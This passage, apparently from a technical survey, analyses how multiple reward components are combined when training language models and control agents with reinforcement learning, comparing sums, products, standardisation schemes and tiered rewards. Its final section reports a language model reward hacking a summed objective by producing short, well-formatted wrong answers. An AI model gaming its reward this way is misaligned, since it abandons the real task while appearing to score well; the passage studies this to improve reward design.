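Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same sum of standardised components, then standardise once more across the whole training batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of components. They motivate it differently. Suppose a group has two responses and there are two 1/0 rewards. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the other earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, so meeting both requirements produces a stronger push. (The paper's own figures are smaller by a factor of √2 because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

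Liu and colleagues wrongly claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in another of their examples. Three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. GDPO does the same, because each response's two standardised scores are exact opposites and add up to zero.

In a task where models learn to call software tools, GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.18% to 32.81% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.33% to 80.66%, averaged over five runs. A version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation got 0% correct formatting. The reason is unclear, since that version ranks the responses within each group exactly as GRPO does.

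They also trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a competition benchmark, were:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
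| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, although its accuracy was still somewhat lower than with no training. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy differences for the two larger models were smaller, and some were positive while others were negative.

### Rare failures and disappearing weights

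Standardising each component makes its influence depend on how often responses succeed. If a share *p* of the group passes a 1/0 check, the gap between passing and failing becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1 - p)}}$$

After a 1/0 reward is standardised within a group, the gap between a pass and a fail is 2 when half the group passes and 4.13 when 15 out of 16 pass. Suppose half of 16 responses are correct and only one response, a correct one, exceeds the length limit. It scores +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, a total of −2.87. A short wrong answer scores −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. The long correct answer therefore ranks below every wrong one, although a plain sum of the two 1/0 rewards would tie them.

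*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to care for people with dementia, notes that GDPO gives large advantages to a component with little variance but a consistent signal, such as safety violations. This could be useful if a rare failure is dangerous. The paper also objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five components. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their equal weights, and suggest giving the standardised components different weights.

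Standardising only the total creates a different problem with weights. Suppose the reward is correctness minus α times a length penalty, and the two are uncorrelated. As *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) shows, GRPO in effect multiplies the penalty by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2 + \alpha^2 \sigma_{\text{length}}^2}}$$

If every answer in the group is correct, $\sigma_{\text{correct}}$ is 0 and α cancels, leaving $1/\sigma_{\text{length}}$. A weight of 0.01 then has the same effect as a weight of 1. The paper fixes this by standardising correctness and length separately and applying α afterwards.

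Multiplication doesn't avoid this. Li and colleagues show that when the total is a task reward *R* times a length factor *S*, the total minus its group mean is

$$R(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \sigma_{RS}$$

where the μ terms are group means and $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance. Because *R* multiplies the difference in length, length has no influence among responses that fail completely. But if every response has *R* = 1, only $S - \mu_S$ remains, and even tiny differences in length again produce full-sized advantages.

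### Multiplying the advantage instead of the reward

Some methods leave the reward alone and multiply the advantage. *Learning When to Think* (2026) contrasts length discounts that act before GRPO's standardisation with decay that acts after it, where the sign comes from the group's outcome. Suppose long answers get a factor of 0.2 and correctness is scored 1/0:

| Answer | Total with discount | Advantage if the discount comes first | Advantage if the discount comes last |
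|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 1 | +1.70 | +1 |
| B (correct, long) | 0.2 | −0.24 | +0.2 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0 | −0.73 | −1 |
| D (wrong, long) | 0 | −0.73 | −0.2 |

When the discount comes first, the long correct answer scores below the group's average, and training makes it less likely. Subtracting a length penalty can have the same effect. In a numerical example in *DRPO* (2025), the penalty lowers a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

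When the discount comes last, B keeps its positive advantage, but D gets only a fifth of C's penalty, because a factor below 1 brings a negative advantage closer to zero. Dividing by length in the original GRPO formula has the same effect.

*Mosaic* (2026) describes this effect in its method for training agents that can spread a task over several sessions. Using more sessions makes a successful attempt's advantage smaller and a failed attempt's advantage less negative. The method does this instead of adding a correction, because a large enough correction could turn a success into a negative signal. It adds a correction only when the outcome advantage is zero.

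Several papers emphasise that their factors preserve the sign. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with δ below 1, is positive and so cannot change the sign of a non-zero advantage. However, this guarantee covers only the sign. In the table, the discount preserves every sign and still ranks D above C.

Scaling down all negative advantages by the same factor does not change the ranking. *CARE What Fails* (2025) multiplies them by a constant of at most 1 and leaves the positive advantage unchanged. With a constant of 0.5, C and D would both get an advantage of −0.5. The ranking can invert only if the factor differs between wrong answers.

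A factor that depends on the sign can prevent the inversion. *STAMP* (2026), a method for training search agents, gives extra credit to steps that uncover evidence. It multiplies the advantage *A* of such a step by 1 + *c* if *A* is positive and by 1 − *c* if *A* is negative, with *c* below 1. At *c* = 0.3, an advantage of +1 becomes 1.3 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.7, so the step gains in both cases. A plain factor of 1.3 would turn −1 into −1.3, penalising useful steps in failed searches more heavily.

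A length penalty must shrink a long answer's advantage when it is positive and increase its magnitude when it is negative. With factors of 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, A, B, C and D receive +1, +0.5, −1 and −1.5, which is the intended ordering.

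## Additive and conditional designs that keep the intended order

Using one length factor for positive advantages and another for negative ones keeps the four answers in order. A designer can apply the same idea to the reward itself, with only one factor to choose. Other designs avoid the sign problem by adding instead of multiplying, or by scoring good and bad outcomes with separate formulas. Each either requires tuning or prevents the agent from making some trade-offs.

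### Dividing negative scores

Let *b* be a base score that can have either sign, and *f* a discount above 0 and at most 1. The total multiplies *b* by *f* if *b* is positive and divides it by *f* if *b* is negative:

$$R = \begin{cases} b f & \text{if } b \ge 0 \\ b / f & \text{if } b < 0 \end{cases}$$

| Answer | Correctness *b* | Concision *f* | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1.15 |
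| B (correct, long) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.73 |
| C (wrong, short) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.52 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.36 |

Because of the sign condition, raising *f* increases a positive total and brings a negative one closer to zero, so the total rises either way. Raising *b* also raises the total for any fixed *f*. A behaviour therefore never scores below one that it dominates, although *f* has no effect when *b* is exactly 0.

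The rule also removes the incentive to pad. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected total is *pf* − (1 − *p*)/*f*, which rises with *f* for every *p*. At *p* = 0.2, short answers average −0.6 and long ones −1.5. Under the plain product, long answers averaged −0.3.

The drawback of dividing negative scores by *f* is that penalties have no limit. A factor of 0.01 turns −1 into −100, and three discounts of 0.5 turn it into −8. A gate of 0 doesn't work because division by zero is undefined. A designer can set a positive minimum for *f*, or multiply negative scores by 2 − *f* instead, which at most doubles a penalty.

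Large penalties also make the model more cautious. If "I don't know" scores 0, a short answer is still worth giving when its chance of being right is above 50%, but a long answer with *f* = 0.5 is worth giving only when that chance is above 80%.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They train language models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 after each sentence. A confidence is faithful if it matches how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers the question many times. The model also predicts how faithful its confidences were, and a number *Z* between 0 and 1 measures how accurate that prediction is. The method multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + *Z*, but only for responses with above-average faithfulness.

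They compared this rule with two variants on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaging over ten datasets:

| What the factor multiplies | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness part, above-average responses only | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness part, all responses | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Whole advantage, responses with above-average faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Both variants can multiply a negative number. In the second row, a response with a faithfulness advantage of −1 gets −2 if the model judged itself perfectly and −1 if it judged itself as badly as possible. Training then discourages good self-judgement. The same happens in the third row when a faithful response has a negative advantage because its answer is wrong or badly formatted.

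The results fit the sign argument, but the sign problem is probably not the whole explanation. Accuracy more than halved, and it fell to 0.19 even in the second row, where the factor is not applied to the accuracy part of the advantage.

### Giving one component a dominant weight

The reward in that method is an ordinary weighted sum. Liu and colleagues claim that its weights prevent any unfaithful output from scoring above a faithful one. A sum can guarantee this only under a certain condition.

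Suppose the priority component has weight *w*, and any two behaviours that differ on it differ by at least *g*. Every other component *j* has weight $w_j$ and lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. In the worst case, the behaviour that does better on the priority component gets the lowest possible score on everything else, and its rival gets the highest. The better behaviour still has the higher total if

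$$w g > \sum_j w_j (u_j - l_j)$$

The smallest weighted gap in the priority component must exceed the combined weighted range of the other components. For the four answers, the correctness gap is 2 on the +1/−1 scale, and concision has a range of 0.5. If correctness has a weight of 1, the weight on concision must stay below 4, the tie point found earlier. *RoboHarness-RL*, with its capped penalty, also meets the condition.

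No finite weight is enough if the priority component varies continuously, because its values can then be arbitrarily close together. This applies to faithfulness, whose score is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the model's actual consistency, averaged over sentences.

| Component | Range | Weight | Weighted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 to 1 | 12 | 12 |
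| Exact format | −1 or 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Partial format | −1 to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Match between confidence and correctness | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last four ranges add up to 11. Faithfulness is therefore certain to decide the ranking only if two responses differ by more than 11/12, or 0.92, on that score. (The paper also gives a narrower combined range for the two format scores, which would lower the threshold to 0.67.)

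An answer with a smaller gap between its stated confidence and its agreement with the model's samples can still receive a lower reward. Suppose the model gives two well-formatted answers to one question. The right answer agrees with 40% of the samples but states a confidence of 0.6, while the wrong answer agrees with 50% and states 0.5. With the tolerance of 0.1 that the paper uses elsewhere, only the wrong answer is faithful, but the right answer gets 16.36 and the wrong one 15.75. This contradicts the claim, though many designers would be happy with the result.

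Raising the weight from 12 to 25 would bring the reward closer to the guarantee by lowering the threshold from 0.92 to 0.44. But in preliminary runs, the same change lowered the faithfulness metric from 0.65 to 0.57 and accuracy from 0.39 to 0.32. Weights of 5 and 8 also gave lower faithfulness than 12, at 0.50 and 0.52. The weight apparently still needs tuning even when the designer knows which component comes first.

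A dominant weight also rules out most trade-offs. If correctness has a weight of 10 and concision can change the total by at most 0.5, the agent gains by switching from its shortest answer to its longest whenever this raises its chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points.

Ranking several components by priority makes the weights grow quickly. Ten 1/0 components can use weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. If scores move in steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1, each weight must be more than ten times the sum of all lower weights. If the lowest weight is 1, the fourth must exceed 1,210.

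A designer can also fit the weights to examples. OpenAI chose the weights in its rule-based rewards (2024) so that the total reward ranked sample responses correctly. Each ranked pair gives one inequality. With weights $w_1$ on 1/0 correctness and $w_2$ on concision, ranking A above B requires $0.5w_2 > 0$, and ranking B above C requires $w_1 > 0.5w_2$. Fitted weights can be much smaller than dominant ones because they don't have to cover the worst case. For the same reason, they guarantee the order only for the sampled pairs.

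### Scoring each case in its own range

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, keep a product but use it only where it is safe. They train language models to play characters who negotiate or cooperate, each with a private goal. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{answer}} \times r_{\text{length}} & \text{if the format is valid} \\ -2 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

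Another language model judges how far the answer advances the character's goal and assigns $r_{\text{answer}}$ a value between 0 and 1. The length factor also lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the answer exceeds a target length. It was added after early models wrote long answers that showed no better strategy.

Neither factor can be negative, so the worst valid answer gets 0, which is 2 points above every invalid one. This avoids a gate that rewards failure. In general, cases keep their order if the highest score in the worse case is below the lowest score in the better one.

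The designer can use a different rule for each case. The cosine length reward scores right answers between 1 and 2 and wrong ones between −10 and 0, so longer answers can gain reward in one case and lose it in the other without a wrong answer ever outscoring a right one. If every case uses the same rule, the design is just a sum with a dominant weight. For example, scoring right answers as 1 plus concision and wrong answers as concision alone is the same as adding 1/0 correctness to concision.

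Any gap between the ranges prevents an inversion, but its size affects training. Suppose a group contains three valid answers and one invalid one:

| Answer | Advantage if invalid answers score −0.1 | Advantage if they score −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, 0.8 | +1.12 | +0.75 |
| Valid, 0.6 | +0.52 | +0.57 |
| Valid, 0.4 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| Invalid | −1.57 | −1.72 |

The larger penalty shrinks the differences between valid answers and gives even the weakest a positive advantage. (Wang and colleagues standardise individual rewards in this way, but also add a second advantage that compares styles of reasoning.) The effect should fade as invalid answers become rare.

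The design also allows no trade-off between format and content. An excellent answer with one formatting error scores lower than a useless answer in the right format, and no higher than gibberish.

### Ranking states in levels

In a task with many steps, keeping the rewards for each step in separate ranges is not enough, because small rewards can add up to more than a large one. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues calculate how far apart the rewards must be when a designer sorts states into levels.

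The simplest version has obstacles, ordinary states and goals, and the episode ends at an obstacle or a goal. The rewards must satisfy

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}}{1 - \gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term is the return from moving through ordinary states forever. For the walking robot that gets −0.2 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, this return is −20. The reward for falling must therefore be below −20, or the robot may do better by falling on purpose.

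Putting the three rewards in the right order doesn't ensure good behaviour. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of rewards for a small grid world, all of which scored lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. Of these sets, 90.5% led to a dominated policy, meaning that another policy was at least as good at reaching the goal early and avoiding lava for longer, and better at some point. The inequality above rules this out in any environment with these three kinds of state.

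With more than three levels, their condition makes every reward zero or negative. Each level's reward must also be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as that of the level above. If the goal scores 0 and the next level −0.1, suitable rewards are:

| Level | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| 3 | −11.1 | −1,010.1 |
| 2 | −111.1 | −101,010.1 |
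| 1 | −1,111.1 | −10,101,010.1 |

These differences in scale resemble those in Neuroflight's coefficients, and they cause numerical problems. To keep neural network training stable, Zhou and colleagues rescaled all rewards to between −1 and 0. This left the rewards for levels above the third within about a millionth of zero, so the agent could barely tell those levels apart. In one of three grid worlds with image inputs, five levels worked best and adding more slowed learning, even though Zhou and colleagues had lowered the discount factor to 0.5 to keep the rewards small. More levels generally helped in the other two.

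The guarantee also leaves open the balance between speed and risk, because many policies can be undominated, some quick and risky and others slow and safe. A designer who wants a particular balance still has to tune the rewards within the allowed ranges.

### Adding log-sigmoid scores

Cases and levels suit rewards with known ranges or clear categories. A reward model trained on human preferences usually has neither, since its scores have no limits and no natural zero. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) turn such scores into probabilities before combining them.

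Their method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response *y* to response *y*′ is

$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. Only differences between scores have a meaning here. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The designer therefore picks a reference response for each prompt and counts *y* as good if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability that *y* is good is then $\sigma(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}})$.

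The logarithm comes from the way language models train. The usual objective is the expected reward *u* minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

Wang and colleagues want a model that behaves like the starting model restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(y)\, p(\text{good} \mid y)$. At β = 1, the two expressions match if $e^{u}$ equals the probability that *y* is good, so

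$$u(y) = \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

For other values of β, the target raises the probability of being good to the power 1/β, and the formula for *u* stays the same.

Now suppose there are several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the judgements on them are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

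$$u(y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_{i,\text{ref}}\big)$$

This sum acts as a logical AND because it ranks responses exactly as a product of numbers between 0 and 1 would. Negative raw scores don't invert the ranking, because raising any raw score always raises the total.

One example from the paper compares a balanced response with a lopsided one:

| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being good on each property | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.99 |
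| Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sum of log-sigmoid scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |

The raw scores tie, while the transformed scores favour the balanced response. The transformation also adds little reward for improving an already good score. At β = 1, raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. The smaller increase seems sensible because a reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably.

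In a 2024 experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, scoring its responses with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best weight between 0.1 and 0.9. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

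The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the raw sum at every distance from the starting model. It also produced more balanced scores, whereas the raw sum often produced a high score on one property and a low one on the other. The advantage appeared even when the model had moved only a little and had few chances to exploit errors in the reward model. This supports the explanation that the log-sigmoid sum works as an AND. But the test required success on both properties, so it doesn't show that the method is better for a designer who would accept some harm in return for more help.

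The results depend heavily on the reference. In a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid with the reference fixed at 0 did worse than using the raw score, while subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. For helpfulness, the researchers set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, then lowered it to the 75th when they trained on both properties. A low reference makes a component level off early, so training puts more emphasis on the other component. The references are therefore tuned instead of the weights.

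The independence assumption can also fail. If two reward models measure nearly the same property, a response with a 50% chance of being good on each has about a 50% chance of being good on both, but the formula counts the shared property twice and gives 25%.

Finally, every log-sigmoid total is negative, so a robot that received one at every step could gain by ending the episode early.

### Constraints and combined policies

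A designer can also avoid fixing a total in advance by maximising one component while requiring another to reach a threshold *c*. The standard method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ and trains the agent on

$$E[r_1] + \lambda\,(E[r_2] - c)$$

Training raises λ while the average of $r_2$ is below the threshold and lowers λ, though never below 0, while the average is above it. The agent therefore always trains on a weighted sum, but training adjusts the weight automatically. This helps if the threshold is easier to choose than a weight, as with a motor's rated temperature. But this method controls only the average, so individual responses or flights can still break the limit.

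This can go wrong in the mine owner's problem. Suppose the owner wants as much of the first mineral as possible and at least 1 unit of the second. Leaving out the constant, the north site scores 3, the south site 3λ and the middle site 1 + λ. North is best when λ is below 1 and south is best when it is above 1, so the agent never chooses the middle site. North yields none of the second mineral, so λ rises until the agent switches to south. South yields more than enough, so λ falls until the agent switches back to north.

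Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, describe constrained methods as often unstable and hard to optimise, and switching of this kind is one possible reason. Their alternative, PRISM, learns a separate "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy from responses that fail on any reward. It combines them each time the model chooses a token. If $z_k$ is the score that positive policy *k* gives a token and $z_-$ is the negative policy's score, the combined score is

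$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \nu z_-$$

where the weights satisfy $\sum_k \alpha_k - \nu = 1$. A user can change the weights after training. In a test with three rewards, giving one of them a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 improved performance on the favoured reward.

The method is less of a break with adding rewards than its title suggests. The best policy for reward $R_k$ alone is proportional to $\mu\, e^{\eta R_k}$, where μ is the reference model and η sets how far the policy may move from it. Multiplying such policies adds the rewards in the exponent:

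$$\prod_k \left(\mu\, e^{\eta R_k}\right)^{\alpha_k} = \mu^{\sum_k \alpha_k}\, e^{\eta \sum_k \alpha_k R_k}$$

In theory, the positive policies make the same trade-offs as a weighted sum of rewards. The negative policy adds strictness, and its training signal comes from a geometric mean of sigmoids, which is a product on a bounded positive scale. In practice, the method differs from a weighted sum because each reward has its own update and the user can choose the weights later.

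On science questions, PRISM raised the overall score of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 62.73, compared with 44.96 for the best method that combined the rewards first. Formatting accounted for most of the gap. On the harder of two tests, 81.25% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with at most 27.68% for the other methods. Accuracy differed much less, at 33.04% against 30.80%.

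For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the overall gain was only 0.6 points. The paper reports a gain of 8.0 points for a smaller Qwen model, but one of the averages used to calculate it is listed as 58.45 when the three numbers it summarises average 47.62. Correcting this error reduces the gain to about 2.6 points.

PRISM also scored highest on helpfulness and harmlessness, but by small margins. Its average was 3.41 against 3.26 on one set of prompts, 3.65 against 3.53 on another and 5.61 against 5.57 on a third.

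All the policies share one network and differ mainly in a short learned prefix, so Liang and colleagues don't need to store several models. But the network must process every token once per policy. With three rewards there are four policies, so the computation is about four times as much, although running the policies in parallel keeps the delay close to that of a single model.

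## Experiments that compare sums with products

A controlled comparison of sums and products would train agents on the same reward components, scaled the same way, and change only the formula that combines them. It would also give the sum sensible weights, because bad enough weights can make almost any sum perform worse than a product. Few experiments meet all these conditions. The *SCOPE-RL* tests, for example, did not include a sum.

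### RE+AL's four control tasks

Mysore and colleagues tested their rule on four standard simulated tasks as well as on the drone. The goal in Half Cheetah and Ant is to make a legged body run forwards. In Pendulum, the goal is to balance a pole upright, and in Acrobot, it is to swing a two-part arm up and keep it there. They trained agents with three algorithms (DDPG, PPO and SAC) on either an additive or a multiplicative total, then scored every agent on both totals.

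An agent should normally do best on the total it trained on. Product-trained agents had the higher multiplicative score in 9 of the 12 pairings of task and algorithm, which is no surprise. More interestingly, they also had the higher additive score in 6 of the 12. These are the average additive scores:

| Task | DDPG, sum-trained | DDPG, product-trained | PPO, sum-trained | PPO, product-trained | SAC, sum-trained | SAC, product-trained |
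|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 2,273 | 1,659 | 1,875 | 1,435 | 949 | 1,260 |
| Ant | 1,687 | 1,543 | 362 | 198 | 1,300 | −138 |
| Acrobot | 463 | 649 | 462 | 514 | 513 | 736 |
| Pendulum | 298 | 349 | 287 | 312 | 416 | 405 |

On every task except Acrobot, the sum-trained agents used the task's default reward with hand-tuned weights, while the product-trained agents used normalised components without tuned weights. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the rescaling rather than from multiplying the rewards.

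On Ant, SAC also failed when Mysore and colleagues trained it on the normalised progress score alone, with nothing to multiply it by, so the product probably did not cause the −138 result. By the same reasoning, the product may not have caused the wins on Half Cheetah and Pendulum.

Whether the lower scores on Half Cheetah are a fault is also debatable. According to Mysore and colleagues, the sum-trained DDPG and PPO agents ran further by pushing more joints to their limits and using more electricity. They call this exploitation, but the default weights already penalize both, and the extra distance earned the agents more reward than the penalties took away. This behavior is a problem only if the weights were wrong.

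Neglect was clearer in Pendulum, where some sum-trained agents balanced the pole but ignored the penalties for speed and torque. The product-trained agents always satisfied all three objectives.

#### Acrobot

Acrobot is the closest to a fair test, since the sum-trained and product-trained agents used the same normalised components. Two components measure how close each part of the arm is to upright, and the other two penalise speed. Product-trained agents scored higher on both the additive and multiplicative totals with all three algorithms. On the multiplicative total, they scored 154 against 36 with DDPG, 101 against 22 with PPO and 180 against 31 with SAC.

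The additive scores are surprising. If agents trained on the product collect more additive reward than agents trained on the sum, the sum-trained agents cannot have found the best policy for the sum. The sum may therefore have favoured the right behaviour but made it harder to find. Mysore and colleagues report that the sum-trained agents got stuck in local optima, where every small change makes the total worse.

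One possible reason is that a sum already gives an arm hanging motionless half the maximum reward, since it scores about 0 on both position components and 1 on both speed components. To swing up, the arm must first lose some of its speed score. Under RE+AL's geometric mean, with ε at 0.001, the motionless arm gets only about 0.03, so moving can barely reduce its reward.

This is good evidence that a product can beat an equally weighted sum, though it comes from one task out of four. It doesn't show that a product beats a well-tuned sum, because a lower weight on speed might also have freed the arm.

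#### Consistency, or failing in the same way

Mysore and colleagues emphasize consistency more than average scores. In 19 of their 24 comparisons, scores varied less among agents trained with products, and in 13 of those 19 the standard deviation was less than half as large.

A small spread in scores can mean that all the agents are stuck in the same bad behaviour. The SAC agents on Ant had a standard deviation of 39 under the product and 226 under the sum. This counts as a win for the product, although all of those agents had probably failed. The same agents also give the product a second win, on the multiplicative total.

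PPO on Ant shows the opposite case. Two-thirds of the agents trained on the sum got stuck and the rest did not, which explains the standard deviation of 606 around a mean of 362. If they had all got stuck, the sum's results would have looked far more consistent.

Dividing each standard deviation by the mean is a rough correction. It makes no sense for the SAC agents with a negative mean, but in the remaining 23 comparisons the product-trained agents have the smaller relative spread 19 times. The overall finding therefore still holds. Two Acrobot comparisons switch in favour of the product, because the product-trained agents had much higher means, and one Half Cheetah comparison switches against it.

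The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons, 24, suggests. They come from only 12 pairs of trained groups, each scored twice, and three-quarters of the pairs mix the effect of the rule with the effect of rescaling. On Acrobot, the product-trained agents had the smaller standard deviation in three of six comparisons, or five of six when the standard deviation is divided by the mean.

#### The drone

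The differences look much larger in flight. RE+AL's controllers tracked commands with an average error of 4.20 degrees per second, lower than that of Neuroflight's one usable controller, and drew 5.86 amps, about a quarter as much current. The main oscillation in the motor signals dropped to about 130 Hz and became much weaker. Training took less than 50 minutes instead of nearly 9 hours.

Mysore and colleagues credit multiplication with most of the gain in consistency, and argue that the new inputs and practice manoeuvres mainly made the task learnable. But they report no run that combines those two changes with an additive reward.

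### Prompts that restyle and translate

*MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) provides a better-matched comparison, using language tasks. A small network was trained to write five-token prompts for a separate language model, which stayed fixed. In one task, the prompt had to make GPT-2 rewrite modern English in the style of Shakespeare. In the other, it had to make a small T5 model translate German into English.

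Each task had three components. The Shakespeare task rewarded keeping the original meaning, matching the style and sounding positive. The translation task rewarded closeness in meaning to a reference translation, word overlap with it (the BLEU score) and sounding positive. Jafari and colleagues included the last of these, which isn't normally a goal of translation, because they wanted a component that would compete with the others.

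The experiment compared four ways of training on these scores. The first used their average. The second multiplied the three scores for each output and then averaged the products over 128 outputs. The third used the hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of outputs dominates. The fourth, MGDA, looks for an update that improves every score at once, without combining them into a total.

For a single output, the hypervolume is the product of its scores. With several outputs, it depends mostly on the best ones. Suppose two outputs score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on two components. Their average product is 0.09 and their hypervolume is 0.17. If a third output scores (0.8, 0.8), the average product rises to 0.27 and the hypervolume to 0.66. Jafari and colleagues prefer the average product because one lucky output can make a mediocre prompt look good when measured by hypervolume.

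On the Shakespeare task, the scores out of 100 were:

| Training rule | Meaning | Style | Positive tone | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 45.7 |
| Product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 42.5 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| MGDA | 22.4 | 66.5 | 38.1 | 42.3 |

As its supporters would expect, the product rule lowered the score for style, where the model was already strong, by 21 points and raised the score for meaning, where it was weak, by 15. The average product of the two scores was about 17% higher than under the average rule. Neither rule was better on both scores, but most people would probably prefer the product rule's results, because a rewrite that loses the original meaning is not much use.

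In translation, training on the product instead of the average made almost no difference. Prompts trained on the average scored 32.1, 32.0 and 46.4 on the three components, and those trained on the product scored 33.0, 31.7 and 46.5. Their average products differed by less than 1%. Prompts trained with the hypervolume rule had a lower average product than those trained on the plain average, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the two volume-based methods work best.

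The comparison isolates the effect of the rule fairly well, because the components, network and training algorithm were the same for each method. However, Jafari and colleagues took each method's results from the point in training where its average product was highest. That choice favours the product rule, since the average rule might have looked better at another point. The figures are also means of three runs with no measure of spread, so the 0.2-point differences in translation could easily be noise.

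### A rising total and falling accuracy

Two papers from 2026 test whether summing rewards can damage the main task in larger language models. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics using GRPO. The total reward was an equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length control, each scored from 0 to 1.

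Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the total shows that the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The model had switched to very short, neatly formatted wrong answers.

A wrong answer with the right format and length gets 2 points, more than the 1 point for a right answer that fails on both. Format and length are also easier to learn than mathematics. Once most of the responses in a group are short and wrong, few right ones are left for GRPO to reinforce, so it is hard for the model to recover.

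Yuan and colleagues propose AMRP, a method that keeps adding the components but adjusts the weights during training. A component gets more weight if its score is lagging behind the others, fluctuating or no longer improving. They also tried a fixed sum with twice as much weight on accuracy as on each of the other two. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks, as percentages:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
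|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training on an equally weighted sum lowered accuracy by 18 points but gave a higher average across the three scores than AMRP did. This result is consistent with the weights, and it counts as reward hacking only because the designers cared more about accuracy than those weights implied.

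Giving accuracy twice the weight of format or length did not quite fix the ordering. With weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, a right answer that fails on format and length ties with a wrong one that succeeds on both. Weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 would rank every right answer above every wrong one, but the comparison unfortunately omits them.

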